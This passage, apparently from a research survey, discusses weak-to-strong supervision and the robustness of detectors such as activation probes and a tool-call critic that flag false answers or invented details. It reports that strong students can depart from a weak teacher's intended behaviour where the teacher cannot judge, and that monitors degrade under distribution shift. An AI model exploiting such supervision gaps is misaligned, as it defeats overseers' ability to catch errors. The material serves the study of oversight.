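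The recovered gap also doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose a weak filter for harmful messages makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, of which 100 are missed harmful messages and 100 are false alarms. A student that removes all the false alarms but none of the misses is 90% accurate. If the ceiling is 96%, the student has recovered 62.5% of the gap, but it catches no more harmful messages than the weak filter did.

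Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied more than accuracy in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, giving students a second goal that conflicted with the behaviour the weak teacher was meant to instil. The students sometimes departed from that behaviour in cases the teacher did not understand, and the problem could worsen as the gap in ability between student and teacher widened. A test limited to cases the weak teacher handles well would miss such failures.

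### Probes that detect false answers

A detector might catch some of the errors that remain after training. One common kind is a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to test whether they still work on unfamiliar data. Most of the training labels came from another model that scored how well each answer agreed with a reference answer, so the probes were trained mostly on a kind of pseudo-label.

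The main tests used two language models, four question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets. Each probe had 1,800 training examples. The measure was the prediction-rejection ratio,

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

Here A is the area under a curve of the average correctness of the remaining answers as a program rejects more of the doubtful ones. A value of 1 means the probe ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The table compares a probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with a simpler measure that needs no training, the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

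| Probe's training data | Short answers, probe | Short answers, model's probability | Long answers, probe | Long answers, model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
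| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The probe did better than the model's own probability on familiar short answers but worse under all four shifts. Of the probes Stacey and colleagues tested on short answers, only one did better than the model's own probability under any shift, by 0.02 and for only one of the two language models.

For long answers, the result depends on how the researchers judge correctness. On medical questions, probes trained and tested with a language model as the judge reached 0.31 and 0.46 under two shifts. When the usual scoring model evaluated the same probes, they were close to chance even on familiar data. The two judges evidently apply different criteria, so a team should compare its automatic judge with human experts before trusting a probe's score.

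Tests on familiar data can't show which design is most robust. With short answers from Llama, a probe on the last layer scored 0.54 on familiar data, not far below the middle-layer probe's 0.63. When the training data came from several datasets for a different task, the last-layer probe fell to −0.14, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.35. The internal activity still contained information about correctness, because simple probes trained on each dataset separately still worked, but the relation between the activity and correctness had changed.

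Stacey and colleagues therefore combined the probe with the model's probability and gave the probability more weight as inputs became less familiar. For short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 with nine other training datasets. Under the three larger shifts it scored 0.57, the same as the probability alone, so its only benefit there was avoiding the unreliable probe.

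Their survey of earlier work found no two papers that tested the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. The text gives the share of papers that tested only one type of shift as 54%, but the accompanying list shows one type for six of the 13 papers that tested any shift (46%) and two types for seven (54%). On either count, much of the evidence that probes are robust comes from narrow tests.

The evaluation by Stacey and colleagues covers only incorrect answers, not harmful ones such as correct instructions for making a poison. Its datasets are in English, so a team that needs a detector for another language would have to hold out whole languages in the same way as tasks.

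### A critic for tool calls

An incorrect answer can do more damage if a language model acts on it. If a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Sydney without giving a date, the assistant may invent one and book the flight. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, trained a critic to catch such invented details before the assistant acts on them. The critic is a small set of additional weights that modifies the model's internal activity. After each proposed action, it outputs "ok", "wrong tool" or the name of the invented detail.

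A simulated user supplied the training data by revealing its request bit by bit, while a program recorded which details it had given. A large language model checked doubtful cases. The automatic labels agreed with human judgement 89% of the time, and a person corrected the labels used for testing. The familiar test already included new tools, and the shifted test used a separate set of tasks based on real software services. The table gives the AUC for detecting invented details, where 0.5 is chance.

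| Model and detector | Familiar tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3-4B, separate judge model | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-4B, simple probe | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, critic | 0.926 | 0.649 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, separate judge model | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, simple probe | 0.833 | 0.514 |

The critic remained accurate under shift for only one of the two models. Even for that model, it caught only 39% of invented details at a threshold that flagged 1% of the other actions, and 68.5% at a threshold that flagged 5%. If 207 of 1,000 shifted actions contained invented details, the critic would catch about 142 of them at the second threshold, miss about 65 and raise about 40 false alarms.

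Uncertainty in the model's choice of words did no better than chance on the shifted tasks, with an AUC of 0.485. The model's own probability had been the most robust signal for short factual answers, but Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that models often invent details with high confidence.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also let the critic block actions and tell the assistant which detail it had invented. The next table shows the effect. A detail counts as correct if the user had supplied it and the task required it.

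| Measure | Familiar, no critic | Familiar, with critic | Shifted, no critic | Shifted, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed details that were correct | 49.7% | 69.8% | 52.5% | 66.8% |
| Required details executed correctly | 54.8% | 54.4% | 26.6% | 25.3% |
| Whole tasks completed | 16.4% | 22.1% | About 2% | About 2% |

On shifted tasks, the critic reduced the share of incorrect details from 47.5% to 33.2%, while task success stayed near 2%. The critic prevented many unwanted actions, a benefit that task success alone does not measure. How much this reduced expected harm depends on what those actions were.

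The critic could not have made the assistant reliable on these tasks. Only 27% of the failed attempts contained the kinds of error it was trained to detect. Most failures had other causes, such as badly formed commands or refusals to take a required action. Even if a perfect critic had turned every attempt in that 27% into a success, the success rate would have reached only about 28%. The actual critic also blocked 13.2% of correct actions on shifted tasks, up from 2.9% on familiar ones, so an operator would need to measure its false alarm rate again before using it with new tools.
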